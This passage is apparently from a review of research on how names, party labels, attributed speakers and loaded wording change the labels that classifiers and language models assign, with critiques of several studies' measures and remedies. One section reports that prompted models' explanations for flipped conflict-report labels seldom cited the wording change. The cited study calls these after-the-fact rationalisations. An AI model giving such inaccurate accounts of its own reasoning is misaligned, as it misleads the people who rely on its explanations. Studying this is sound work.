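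Swaps can also change the correct label in other tasks. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) gives the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi", which should get very different sentiment scores. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs whose correct labels differ. One such pair is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", since only the first is a common insult.

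Garg and colleagues also showed that a classifier can miss more toxic comments if it treats every swap as harmless. They trained a toxicity classifier to give nearly the same score whichever identity group a comment mentioned. It misclassified 83 toxic comments that an ordinary classifier had caught and corrected only 20 of the ordinary classifier's mistakes. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterfactual.

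### Measures for paired swaps

Prabhakaran and colleagues took online comments containing "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial celebrities, and ran a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier on every version. In a simpler example, the toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90, and the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry, 0.74 with Taylor Swift and 0.69 with Rihanna. With a threshold of 0.75, only the first two sentences count as toxic.

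They defined three measures of such differences. Let $f(x)$ be the score of the original comment and $f(x_n)$ its score with name $n$.

- Score sensitivity is the average of $f(x_n) - f(x)$ over all comments. Each name has its own value, which is positive if the name raises the score.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across the names, averaged over comments. For the four sentences above it is about 0.08.
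- Score range is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, again averaged over comments. For the four sentences it is 0.21.

Adding names to the list can widen the range but never narrow it, so ranges are comparable only between tests that use the same list. Comparisons must also account for the scale of the scores. In the test by Prabhakaran and colleagues, toxicity scores ran from 0 to 1 and sentiment scores from −1 to 1, a scale twice as long. Across comments from four sources, the average range was 0.10 to 0.12 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment, and they conclude that the sentiment classifier was much more sensitive to names. After correcting for scale, the sentiment range was still wider, but by less than a factor of two.

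For labels, they compared the set of comments that the classifier flagged as toxic before the swap, $A$, with the set it flagged afterwards, $B$:

$$\text{label distance} = 1 - \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The label distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. It differs from a flip rate because its denominator excludes comments that stay non-toxic. Suppose a classifier flags 50 of 1,000 comments before a swap and 50 afterwards, with 45 in common. Ten labels have flipped, so the flip rate is 1%, but the label distance is 10 out of the 55 comments flagged at least once, or 18%.

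Garg and colleagues introduced counterfactual token fairness, which requires a classifier's score to stay almost the same when one identity word replaces another. They measure departures from it with a gap:

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x'\in\Phi(x)}|f(x)-f(x')|$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of swapped versions of text $x$. Their ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a difference of 0.96. The average gap was 0.14 across short non-toxic comments and 35 identity words. They focused on non-toxic comments because they expected fewer asymmetric pairs among them.

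The gap uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which group the classifier treats worse. A tester should also report signed differences and count flips by direction, making each swap both ways. If a classifier is less likely to label violence as Violence against civilians when soldiers commit it, changing "rebels" to "soldiers" should move some labels from Violence against civilians to Battles, and the reverse swap should move some in the other direction. If both swaps move labels towards Battles, a preference for one side can't explain this, and the edit itself may be affecting the labels.

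### Group gaps compare different events

A paired swap compares a classifier's results on two versions of one report, while a group disparity compares its results on different reports, such as those about soldiers and those about rebels. Muki and Owolabi measured three group disparities between state and non-state events for the label Violence against civilians. The first is the difference in how often a model assigns the label, whether or not the label is correct. The second is the difference in detection rates, which count only events that ACLED coded as violence against civilians. The third is the difference in false-alarm rates, which count only the other events.

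The table gives state events minus non-state events in percentage points. An asterisk marks an error gap with a p-value below 0.05.

| Model and country | Gap in assigned labels | Gap in detection | Gap in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroConfliBERT, Nigeria | −30.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| AfroConfliBERT, Cameroon | −5.8 | −1.0 | +8.4* |
| AfroConfliLLAMA, Nigeria | −31.7 | −6.6* | −0.8 |
| Llama, Nigeria | −36.4 | 0.0 | −17.7* |
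| Mistral, Nigeria | −32.3 | −22.5* | −5.3* |
| Mistral, Cameroon | −16.4 | +2.9 | −14.5* |
| OLMo, Nigeria | −32.7 | −12.5* | −7.3* |
| OLMo, Cameroon | −10.2 | +8.9* | −8.3* |

Most of AfroConfliBERT's 30.7-point gap in Nigeria, which Muki and Owolabi interpret as severe bias in favour of the state, comes from ACLED's own labels. Those labels record attacks on civilians in a much smaller share of the state events. AfroConfliBERT agreed with ACLED on 97.2% of the 1,000 Nigerian events, so it made 28 errors. With 500 events in each group, those errors would account for 28 out of 500, or 5.6 points, even if every one had widened the gap. A classifier that matched ACLED exactly would still show a gap of at least 25 points.

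The Nigerian disparity comes from comparing different events, not from a paired swap, so the paper's abstract is inaccurate in describing it as found "in identical tactical contexts". A state event without the label also doesn't necessarily count as a legitimate battle, since it could be an arrest or a protest.

In Cameroon, AfroConfliBERT assigned the label less often to state events, but its false-alarm rate was 8.4 points higher for them. The lower labelling rate suggests a bias in favour of the state. The higher false-alarm rate suggests a bias against it, and is better evidence because it compares the model's labels with ACLED's.

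Mistral's 22.5-point gap in Nigeria is a real gap in errors. When ACLED had recorded an attack on civilians, Mistral was much less likely to recognise it if the event involved state forces. Whatever the cause, a monitor that relied on Mistral would undercount those attacks. The total of 273 attacks on civilians and AfroConfliBERT's results imply that the estimate is based on roughly 45 to 75 events involving state forces.

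The gap doesn't show that Mistral responded to the word "soldiers", because attacks by state forces may be harder to recognise. Soldiers who kill suspected militants after capturing them, for example, are easier to mistake for a fighting force than gunmen who raid a village. OLMo's detection gap favoured the state in Nigeria and went the other way in Cameroon, which is hard to explain by a fixed view of soldiers. (Neither of OLMo's detection results would survive correction for the 24 error comparisons across both countries, though Mistral's would.)

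Swapping the attackers in those reports would distinguish between the two explanations, but the actor substitutions listed in Muki and Owolabi's tables are near-synonyms such as "military personnel" and "government troops". The flip rates for actor substitution, at most 20% for any model, are therefore little evidence of how often labels would change if the attacker were from a different side.

Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can pass a test that compares errors across groups and fail a paired test, or the reverse. Suppose that in one archive the army only ambushes rebels, and rebels only raid villages. A classifier that looked only at the attacker's name could label every report correctly, with no gap in errors between the two sides, but would be wrong if a tester edited a report so that the army raided a village. Another classifier might ignore names but fail to recognise torture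 as violence. Its labels would never flip under a swap, but it would miss more attacks by whichever side used torture more.

### Party names on policy statements

Party names affect human coders as well as models. In 2018, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had ten people judge whether 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos took a positive, negative or neutral stance on immigration. They removed the real party's name and randomly added one of four party names or none, so that "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". The coders judged statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

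Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model judged every statement ten times under each of the five conditions, and the researchers took the majority answer. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the probability of each label compared with no party name.

| Party named | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
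|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

These are net changes, so the Greens' name must have changed at least about 14% of the labels. The centre-right People's Party's name had a smaller negative effect, which was significant only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements. No condition used an invented party, but the extra words alone can't explain why the labels shifted in opposite directions for the Greens' and the Freedom Party's names.

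Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names affect the models more than people. The Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 45.6 points for the models and 22 for the human coders. The 13.9 in the table comes from the same labels as the 45.6, but it reflects all 200 statements, many of which are so clearly positive or negative that no party name would change their labels. The 45.6 applies to a statement of typical tone, which the models would probably have called neutral without a name.

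The comparison with people is less certain than it looks from the two numbers. The models gave much the same answer each time they judged a text, whereas human coders also disagree for reasons unrelated to the party. In logistic regression, that extra variation makes an effect look smaller. It would be safer to compare the average change over all 200 statements for both groups.

Whether these flips are errors is also debatable. "A modern and objective immigration policy" means almost nothing by itself, but from the Freedom Party it probably means less immigration. A codebook for labeling the party's position could allow coders to use that knowledge, but if they are supposed to label only the words on the page, a vague statement should be neutral whichever name is attached. The first approach would be a serious problem for a researcher measuring how far parties had moved from their reputations,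 because the labels would partly reproduce those reputations.

### Politicians' names in news sentences

A larger test used a task in which the name should matter less. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) asked models what sentiment a sentence expressed towards the politician it named. They put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 sentences from European news outlets and tested seven models in six languages, producing nearly 25 million predictions. The models ranged from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini.

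The researchers first removed sentences that a swap would make false or ungrammatical. "US President Donald Trump", for example, doesn't work with another politician's name. They also wrote a male and a female version of each sentence.

With so many names, a simple comparison of pairs is unwieldy, so they measured how widely each sentence's labels were spread. If $p_k$ is the share of names for which a sentence gets label $k$, its entropy is

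$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The entropy is zero if every name gets the same label. It is 0.47 if 90% of the names get "neutral" and 10% get "negative", and 1.58 if the three labels are equally common. The inconsistency score is the average over all sentences. (These values use base-2 logarithms; another base would rescale them.)

Every combination of model and language showed some inconsistency. Entropy doesn't measure which names got more favourable labels, so Elbouanani and colleagues also compared average sentiment by political alignment. The models gave more positive labels to left, centre-left and centrist politicians and more negative ones to right and far-right politicians. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. They were also larger in Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B than in the smaller models from the same families.

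The 25 million predictions all rest on 450 sentences, so the result is less precise than it looks. Politicians' names also carry information about nationality, ethnicity and fame, which could affect the labels. The researchers partly addressed this by creating a fictional name to match each politician's gender, birth year and country. The fictional names reduced inconsistency but did not eliminate it, and in most cases they slightly raised accuracy. This suggests that the models were using what they had learned about the real people.

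### Changing the named speaker

Two other studies changed the supposed author of a statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) write 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, then rate how far they agreed with each one. The models rated every statement both with no named author and under nine attributions, including "a person", "a person from China" and each of the four models.

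When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. Attributing the text to a person from China lowered agreement for all four models. DeepSeek Reasoner, developed by a Chinese company, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 points. On politics and international relations, agreement dropped by 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok, 4.5 for Mistral and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

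DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Germani and Spitale describe the general pattern as anti-Chinese bias, but in this case the 0% rating may reflect a mismatch between the speaker and the opinion. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek's agreement was 1.2 points higher when statements were attributed to a Chinese person.

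Agreement is not a codebook label, so these drops can't be converted into flip rates. A model could disagree with a statement because of its author and still identify its topic correctly. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closer comparison for news reports, a 2025 study by Park and Kim. In that study, naming the news outlet shifted models' ratings of an unchanged article's political bias towards the outlet's known leaning. This is a reason to test edits such as "according to state media" separately for each outlet, since the effects of a left-wing and a right-wing paper could cancel out in an average.

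Yeste and colleagues ran their own test before Spain's general election of November 2026. They started with 7,299 cleaned posts on X by the leaders of the three main parties: Pedro Sánchez (centre-left), Alberto Núñez Feijóo (centre-right) and Santiago Abascal (radical right). They selected 1,075 posts about the economy, household costs, immigration or corruption, replaced the leaders' and parties' names with placeholders, and showed each post with no author and under each leader's name.

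Instead of classifying the posts, the model, gpt-oss-20b, simulated whether each of 791 invented people with different values would support a post (scored 1), reject it (−1) or be neutral (0). Sánchez's name and Feijóo's each lowered the average score by 0.10, and Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. About 30% of answers changed when Sánchez's name appeared, with 18.9% of all answers becoming less supportive and 11.5% more supportive. For Abascal, 25.0% became less supportive and 10.4% more supportive.

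The effect depended on the politics of the invented person, which the researchers had asked about separately.

| Invented person | Sánchez named | Feijóo named | Abascal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.047 | −0.116 | −0.288 |
| Centre | −0.123 | −0.121 | −0.195 |
| Right | −0.129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |

Sánchez's and Feijóo's names had the same average effect only because left and right reacted in opposite ways.

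The posts also show how much a group comparison can differ from a paired one. With no author named, Sánchez's posts scored 0.47 on average and Abascal's −0.35, a difference of 0.82. On identical posts, the effects of their names differed by only 0.09. Most of the gap therefore came from what the two leaders had written, although the model may have recognised some authors from their positions.

The design may have enlarged the effects. The prompt told the model to use the displayed speaker when judging a post, which an ordinary classification prompt wouldn't do. Some attributions also made little sense. One of Feijóo's posts accused Sánchez, whose name had been replaced with "political actor", of boasting about job creation, and the model also saw this post under Sánchez's name. A keyword check found that at least 46% of the posts were implausible under one of the names. Support fell more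 for those implausible pairings than for posts shown under their real author's name, but Yeste and colleagues warn that the two groups contain different posts.

The main test also lacked a neutral name, so support might have fallen under any name. Yeste and colleagues had invented two Spanish politicians to check that the model had information about the real leaders, but they didn't use these names in the main test. The differences between the three leaders are better evidence that the leaders' identities affected the model's output, because a general effect of adding a name wouldn't explain them. But the results come from a single model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and they describe simulated readers rather than labels.

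### Hiding the names

If names distort the labels, one remedy is to remove them before classification. Garg and colleagues replaced every identity word on a list with one placeholder. The gap for those words necessarily fell from 0.14 to zero, and overall performance barely changed. For words outside the list, the gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.090. The placeholder also picked up an association with toxicity. The toxicity score for "Some people are gay" fell from 0.98 to 0.61, but the score for "Some people are straight" rose from 0.02 to 0.61, so a 0.5 threshold would label both sentences toxic.

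Adding a penalty during training for any difference between the scores of swapped versions worked better. With the strongest penalty, the gap was 0.002 for the listed words and 0.076 for the others, and both of those sentences scored 0.14. This was also the classifier that lost the 83 toxic comments.

In conflict reports, a placeholder has to keep the facts needed to apply the codebook. "Armed group A killed a farmer" hides whether the killers were Boko Haram or a local militia but still allows the correct label. "Actor A killed a farmer" leaves the label undetermined, because the event would be a riot if the actor were a mob. Even "armed group A" may not hide much if the next sentence mentions the group's barracks.

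## Fine-tuned encoders compared with general-purpose models

In the West African test, framing edits changed 6 of AfroConfliBERT's 527 labels across the two countries, or 1.1%. For the four prompted models, the share was between 8.0% and 21.3%. The choice of reports exaggerates this gap, because the encoder had labelled 38 of the 40 disputed reports correctly before any edits. The rest of the gap could come from what the encoder learned from ACLED's labels, from wider margins between its scores, from test reports that resemble its training data, or from having a fixed output layer instead of a prompt. If the encoder's advantage depends on that resemblance to its training data, it may disappear on new reports.

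### The same design with and without training

AfroConfliLLAMA, which Muki and Owolabi fine-tuned on the same records as the encoder, helps to separate the effect of training from that of design.

| Labels changed, both countries | Llama, prompted | AfroConfliLLAMA | AfroConfliBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All framing edits (527 texts) | 74 (14.0%) | 31 (5.9%) | 6 (1.1%) |
| Condemning phrases only (78 texts) | 16 (20.5%) | 6 (7.7%) | 3 (3.8%) |
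| Neutral controls (34 texts) | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (8.8%) | 0 |

Training cut Llama's flips by more than half without changing its design. Flips under the neutral controls also halved, so training may have made the model steadier in general rather than taught it to ignore loaded words. The control counts are too small to confirm this.

The encoder flipped even less often, but this may be mostly due to its earlier training rather than its architecture. It started from ConfliBERT, which had already been trained on text about conflict, while AfroConfliLLAMA started from a general model.

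### Learning the codebook's conventions

Labelled examples can teach a classifier rules that a label's name leaves out. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) measured how often this matters by replacing the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a "typed decision model". Such a model takes a text and a question with a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option without training on the task. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method was trained on the paper's own labels.

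Jev scored lower on 34 test sets, and the researchers judged that the main cause on 18 of them was an annotation convention that the label's name didn't convey. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators also used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave 150 test posts that label, and Jev gave it to 85.

*State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar division. Most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder at identifying sentiment, which readers can judge without special rules. But encoders beat most prompted models at identifying genre and topic, where the labels follow written guidelines.

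This could explain some of the flips on conflict reports. A model without ACLED's rules has to rely on the ordinary meaning of the category names. "Violence against civilians" sounds like a condemnation, so the model may treat "unprovoked" as evidence for that category. Training on thousands of ACLED's labels, which depend on whether the victims could fight back, should weaken that association. Muki and Owolabi could have tested this by running the same edits with ACLED's definitions in the prompt.

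Generative models can also learn conventions. Šuppa and Kopčan trained several models on the same 500 labels. The encoders closed a median of 59% of the accuracy gap between Jev and the published methods, while a fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B closed 97%. The Qwen model is far larger than the encoders, and these figures measure accuracy rather than flips, but they provide no evidence that the encoder design is better at learning a codebook.

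### Wider margins

An edit flips a label only if it shifts the scores by more than that label's lead. Training on many examples tends to produce large leads, so the word "unprovoked" may shift the encoder's scores as much as a prompted model's without flipping the label. The encoder's confidence barely changed on the Cameroonian reports, but that doesn't rule this out, because probabilities near certainty change little even when the raw scores shift substantially. Comparing the shifts in raw scores would settle the question, but Muki and Owolabi do not report them.

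Accurate classifiers often have wide margins, but accuracy is not a reliable measure of margin width. Gemma was the least accurate of the four prompted models, yet it had the lowest flip rate, at 8.0%. It labelled almost every disputed Nigerian report as Violence against civilians, so it resembled a classifier that always gives one answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics, and likewise found that high accuracy on each wording did not guarantee the same answer across wordings.

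Some evidence supports the opposite view. In Zhao and Yang's health test, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69.7% of the plain questions correctly and Mistral 7B 57.7%. Depending on the dataset, a false health claim in the prompt changed 5% to 11% of Llama's answers and 15% to 38% of Mistral's.

### Overlap with the training data

Muki and Owolabi do not say whether the 81,104 training events excluded the 2,000 test events. Both sets come from ACLED's African records. If they overlap, the encoder may have trained on the original version of a test report and its correct label. An edited version that differs by one word would probably still get the memorised label, whatever the word meant. The encoder mislabelled 57 of the 1,000 Cameroonian events, so it can't have memorised them all, but partial overlap would still inflate its accuracy and stability.

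Splitting the events by date avoids this problem. *ConflLlama* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the Global Terrorism Database and split the events at 1 January 2017, which gave 171,514 training events.

Even without overlap, the test reports were unusually similar to the training reports. ACLED's own researchers write the notes, so both sets share a style, a vocabulary and many of the same armed groups. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) measured how much such similarity can help. The classifiers labeled social-media posts from 10 datasets as joy, sadness, anger or fear. On a scale from 0 to 100, encoders fine-tuned on the same dataset scored about one point higher than the three best general systems, while encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset scored 8 to 15 points lower.

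A monitor that ran AfroConfliBERT on newspaper articles would be closer to the second case. Loaded wording is also most likely to appear in newspapers, and Muki and Owolabi did not test the encoder on them.

### A fixed output layer

Prompting a general-purpose model adds sources of instability that a fine-tuned encoder does not have. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Before the swap, OLMo 2 7B missed 80% of the harmful cases on one dataset and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. After the swap, it missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

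A preference for one letter can't directly explain the flips in West Africa, because both versions of each report used the same prompt. It could still contribute indirectly by leaving some labels almost tied.

Decision models choose from a fixed list of options but are otherwise general-purpose, so they can be used to test the effect of output format separately. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) renamed and reordered the options in questions about tables. Two decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, changed far fewer answers than Qwen3.8-27B, the generative model on which both are based. Other models with the same interface lacked this stability, so the format alone did not produce it. Piccolo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accuracy. A small decision model beat a generative model of the same size by ten points, and they attribute the difference to the decision model's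 training, because reading label probabilities directly from the generative model did not close the gap.

AfroConfliLLAMA also became much steadier with training, even though it still generates its answers. The evidence therefore supports training more than the output layer as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the models learned the codebook, gained wider margins or memorised reports.

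### Which words the encoder relied on

Muki and Owolabi also looked for causes inside the encoder with layer integrated gradients, a method that divides a classifier's score among the words of a text. It starts with the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) of a baseline text, here made entirely of blank filler, and changes them in small steps to the embeddings of the real report. At each step, the method measures how much a small change in each token's numbers would change the score for the predicted label.

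If $e$ is the report's embeddings, $b$ is the baseline's and $F$ is the score, the attribution for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_d (e_{i,d}-b_{i,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(b+\alpha(e-b)\bigr)}{\partial e_{i,d}}\,d\alpha$$

where $d$ runs over the numbers in an embedding. Muki and Owolabi approximated the integral with 50 steps. The attributions of all the tokens add up to the difference between the report's score and the baseline's.

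In 12 of 20 reports, the token with the highest attribution was an action verb such as "killed" or "ambushed". In the other 8, it was a full stop or closing bracket. Muki and Owolabi take the verbs as confirmation that the encoder relies on factual actions and is unaffected by loaded adjectives. They take the punctuation as a sign that the encoder's stability may partly reflect memorised formatting.

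Both conclusions go beyond the evidence. With 20 reports, the true share of verbs could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. The top token may also account for only a small part of the score. A full stop might rank highly because the baseline has no sentence structure, and a different baseline could give a different ranking.

The word with the highest attribution in a report doesn't show how adding "unprovoked" would affect the label. Muki and Owolabi planned to compare attributions before and after each flip, but the encoder never flipped on the Cameroonian reports. They could instead have measured the attribution of the inserted word. A simple test of the punctuation result would have been to delete the full stops and check whether any labels changed. They also did not apply the method to the prompted models, which may rely on verbs as much as the encoder does.

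### The reasons that prompted models gave

Muki and Owolabi compared the reasons the generative models gave for their labels. After an edit flipped a label, they gave the model both versions of the report and used a longer prompt to ask for one line each on the actors, the actions and the reason for the category, with at most 20 words per line. They then checked whether the reasons had changed and whether the model cited the edit as the cause.

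| Model | Flips examined | Reasons changed | Edit cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18 | 94.4% | 16.7% |
| Llama | 44 | 97.7% | 18.2% |
| Mistral | 48 | 81.2% | 8.3% |
| OLMo | 68 | 83.8% | 10.3% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 11 | 36.4% | 0% |

The prompted models' explanations mentioned the edit in only 22 of 178 flips. Muki and Owolabi conclude that the explanations were made up after the fact.

The result shows that a monitor can't rely on a model's explanation to reveal a framing effect, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the flips. About 18 of the 178 flips came from neutral controls or the removal of place names, where there was no loaded word to cite. The lines were short, and the prompt did not ask what had changed between the versions. The longer prompt may also have produced a different label from the one that flipped, in which case the reasons explained that different label.

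The high rates of changed reasons are hard to interpret without a comparison. A model may word its reasons differently after any edit, so the researchers would also need to measure how often the reasons changed when an edit left the label unchanged.

The paper also gives two incompatible tests for made-up reasons. Its appendix treats a reason as suspect if it stays the same after a flip, while its results section does so if the reason changes without mentioning the edit. AfroConfliLLAMA did worst on the appendix's test, with unchanged reasons in 7 of 11 flips. Fine-tuning on labels may have made it worse at writing explanations.

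### When training adds a shortcut

Training makes a classifier less sensitive to irrelevant words only if those words don't predict the labels in its training data. The toxicity classifier that scored "Some people are gay" as 98% toxic and the BERT models that failed on negated hate in HateCheck had all been trained on labelled comments.

Su and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became more sensitive to the trust labels on sources after they used reinforcement learning to train it to check claims. They rewarded correct verdicts, correct formatting and good citations, but did not include the labels in the reward. The share of confident verdicts that flipped when they swapped the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main test, and it also rose in the other five settings. Accuracy changed little, from 67.0% to 65.1%, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem. The model may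 have learned this shortcut from its training data, where the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source. The four-billion-parameter version showed no consistent change.

An encoder trained on conflict reports could learn similar shortcuts from the names of armed groups. The West African test would not have exposed these shortcuts because most of its actor substitutions were near-synonyms.

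### Larger and newer models

The prompted models in the West African test were small, and the accuracy gap has narrowed since. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned encoders matched or exceeded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard benchmarks of reviews, news and encyclopaedia topics, at much lower cost. In the emotion test by Piccolo and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna and two decision models scored within about a point of encoders trained on the same dataset. The data can't exclude a true gap of 4 to 5 points, and on individual datasets either approach won by up to 22 points. These three systems' scores also varied little with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of about one point.

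Accuracy can stay stable while individual labels flip, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. There is also little direct evidence on framing. *NumPert* (2025) edited the numbers in true claims while keeping the claims true. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell by 15.6 points when the edits made numbers approximate and by 17.1 points when they replaced numbers with ranges. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed by less than two points in either case. Lower initial accuracy does not explain Llama's larger changes, since it scored 87% on the original claims and o3 scored 76%.

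*GPF-LiveNews* (2026) measured how much models' writing about news varied with the social group named. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.033 and 0.039 for variation in meaning, while three older Claude models scored between 0.061 and 0.076. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also from 2026, scored 0.061, and newer models showed no clear improvement on the measure of sentiment.

These results suggest that some newer models are steadier, but they don't include flip rates for loaded wording with neutral controls. The most useful next experiment would be to run a current frontier model and a fine-tuned encoder on the same random sample of reports about events from after the encoder's training period.

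### Training on edited pairs

The most direct way to make a classifier ignore an edit is to train it on both versions of a text with the same correct label. Su and colleagues did this with swapped trust labels. The training lowered the four-billion-parameter model's flip rate by 7% to 35% in four of six settings without reducing accuracy. A 35% reduction would take a flip rate of 10% to 6.5%. The improvement also held when the researchers removed the trust labels instead of swapping them.

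The method doubled the number of answers the model generated for each claim during training and had no detectable effect on the eight-billion-parameter model. The gains came from fewer changes to or from "not enough information", while reversals between "supports" and "refutes" did not become less frequent.

A consistency loss or reward also penalises differences between the two answers. In Su and colleagues' version, the model gained a point if both verdicts were the same and correct, lost a point if they differed, and got nothing if they were the same but wrong. Without the last rule, the model could have earned points by giving one answer to everything. This reward brought no detectable improvement in the main test without the paired training, at any of three strengths. When added to the paired training, it helped with the swap used in training but not with other edits.

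Both methods also depend on the edits preserving the correct label. Otherwise the classifier learns to ignore words that matter, as happened when Garg and colleagues' penalty made their classifier miss toxic comments.

### Changing the prompt

A fuller codebook costs less than training because it only lengthens the prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences stating annotation conventions to Jev's basic questions, which raised its score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). They also used 500 labelled examples to search automatically for better questions. Combined with calibrating the answers, this closed a median of 72% of the gap to the published methods. The median search cost $1.66. They did not measure whether either change reduced flips.

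*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that some decision models answered based on an option's name even when it conflicted with the supplied definition, and traced this to how the prompt presented the options. A model might therefore classify a text based on the name "Violence against civilians" even if the prompt defines that category correctly.

Telling a model to ignore an irrelevant feature can also raise its flip rate. When Su and colleagues instructed models not to let trust labels decide the verdict, the flip rate rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset they tried. The increase came mostly from abstentions, which the same prompt encouraged when sources were weak.

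Few-shot prompting, which puts labelled examples in the prompt, had mixed effects in the West African study. The table gives the number of Cameroonian battles mislabelled as Violence against civilians, out of 339, then the number of attacks on civilians mislabelled as Battles, out of 362. The columns probably refer to the number of examples per category, in which case the longest prompt contained 30 examples.

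| Model | No examples | Three examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 62 / 0 | 22 / 9 | 34 / 7 |
| Llama | 35 / 0 | 19 / 15 | 12 / 13 |
| Mistral | 16 / 6 | 32 / 1 | 36 / 1 |
| OLMo | 14 / 6 | 11 / 6 | 38 / 3 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 1 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 4 / 6 |

With three examples, Llama's errors became much more evenly balanced, but the total fell only from 35 to 34. With five examples, it fell to 25. Mistral's errors became more lopsided with examples, and OLMo's did when the number of examples rose from three to five. Muki and Owolabi describe the examples as a refinement for AfroConfliLLAMA, although its errors between these two categories rose from 4 to 10.

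The choice of examples may have contributed, since all five examples of violence against civilians had soldiers or police as the attackers and none showed a rebel group attacking villagers. The examples also came from the same Cameroonian and Nigerian datasets as the test events. The study does not report flip rates for these prompts, so it is unknown whether examples make a model less sensitive to loaded words.

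### Voting and abstaining

Another option is to classify several rewordings of a report and take the majority label. If each rewording had an independent 20% chance of getting the wrong label, a majority of five would be wrong 5.8% of the time, but each report would need five classifications. If every rewording keeps the word "unprovoked", though, the errors will not be independent, and voting will remove random noise but leave the framing effect. In the FRAGILE test, Hwang and colleagues took the majority of ten answers to each version, and value-laden stories still flipped more than a third of decisions. To reduce the framing effect, the rewordings would have to remove the loaded language, which risks removing facts as well.

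A monitor can also send low-confidence reports to human coders. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, Mistral labelled 53% of the Cameroonian reports and its accuracy rose from 69.5% to 81.1%. Gemma's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 80.3%, but it labelled only 28% of the reports. Šuppa and Kopčan tried a similar rule on six test sets where Jev was less accurate than the published method. On three of them, Jev usually reached the published figure when it answered only the confident cases, which made up 41% to 87% of the items.

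These gains are in accuracy, and the effect on flips could be smaller. A threshold catches labels close to the boundary, but an edit can also move a model from one confident answer to another. When Su and colleagues raised the trust label of one source for a claim about social distancing at a funeral, their four-billion-parameter model switched from "supports" to "refutes", with a stated confidence of 0.95 both times.
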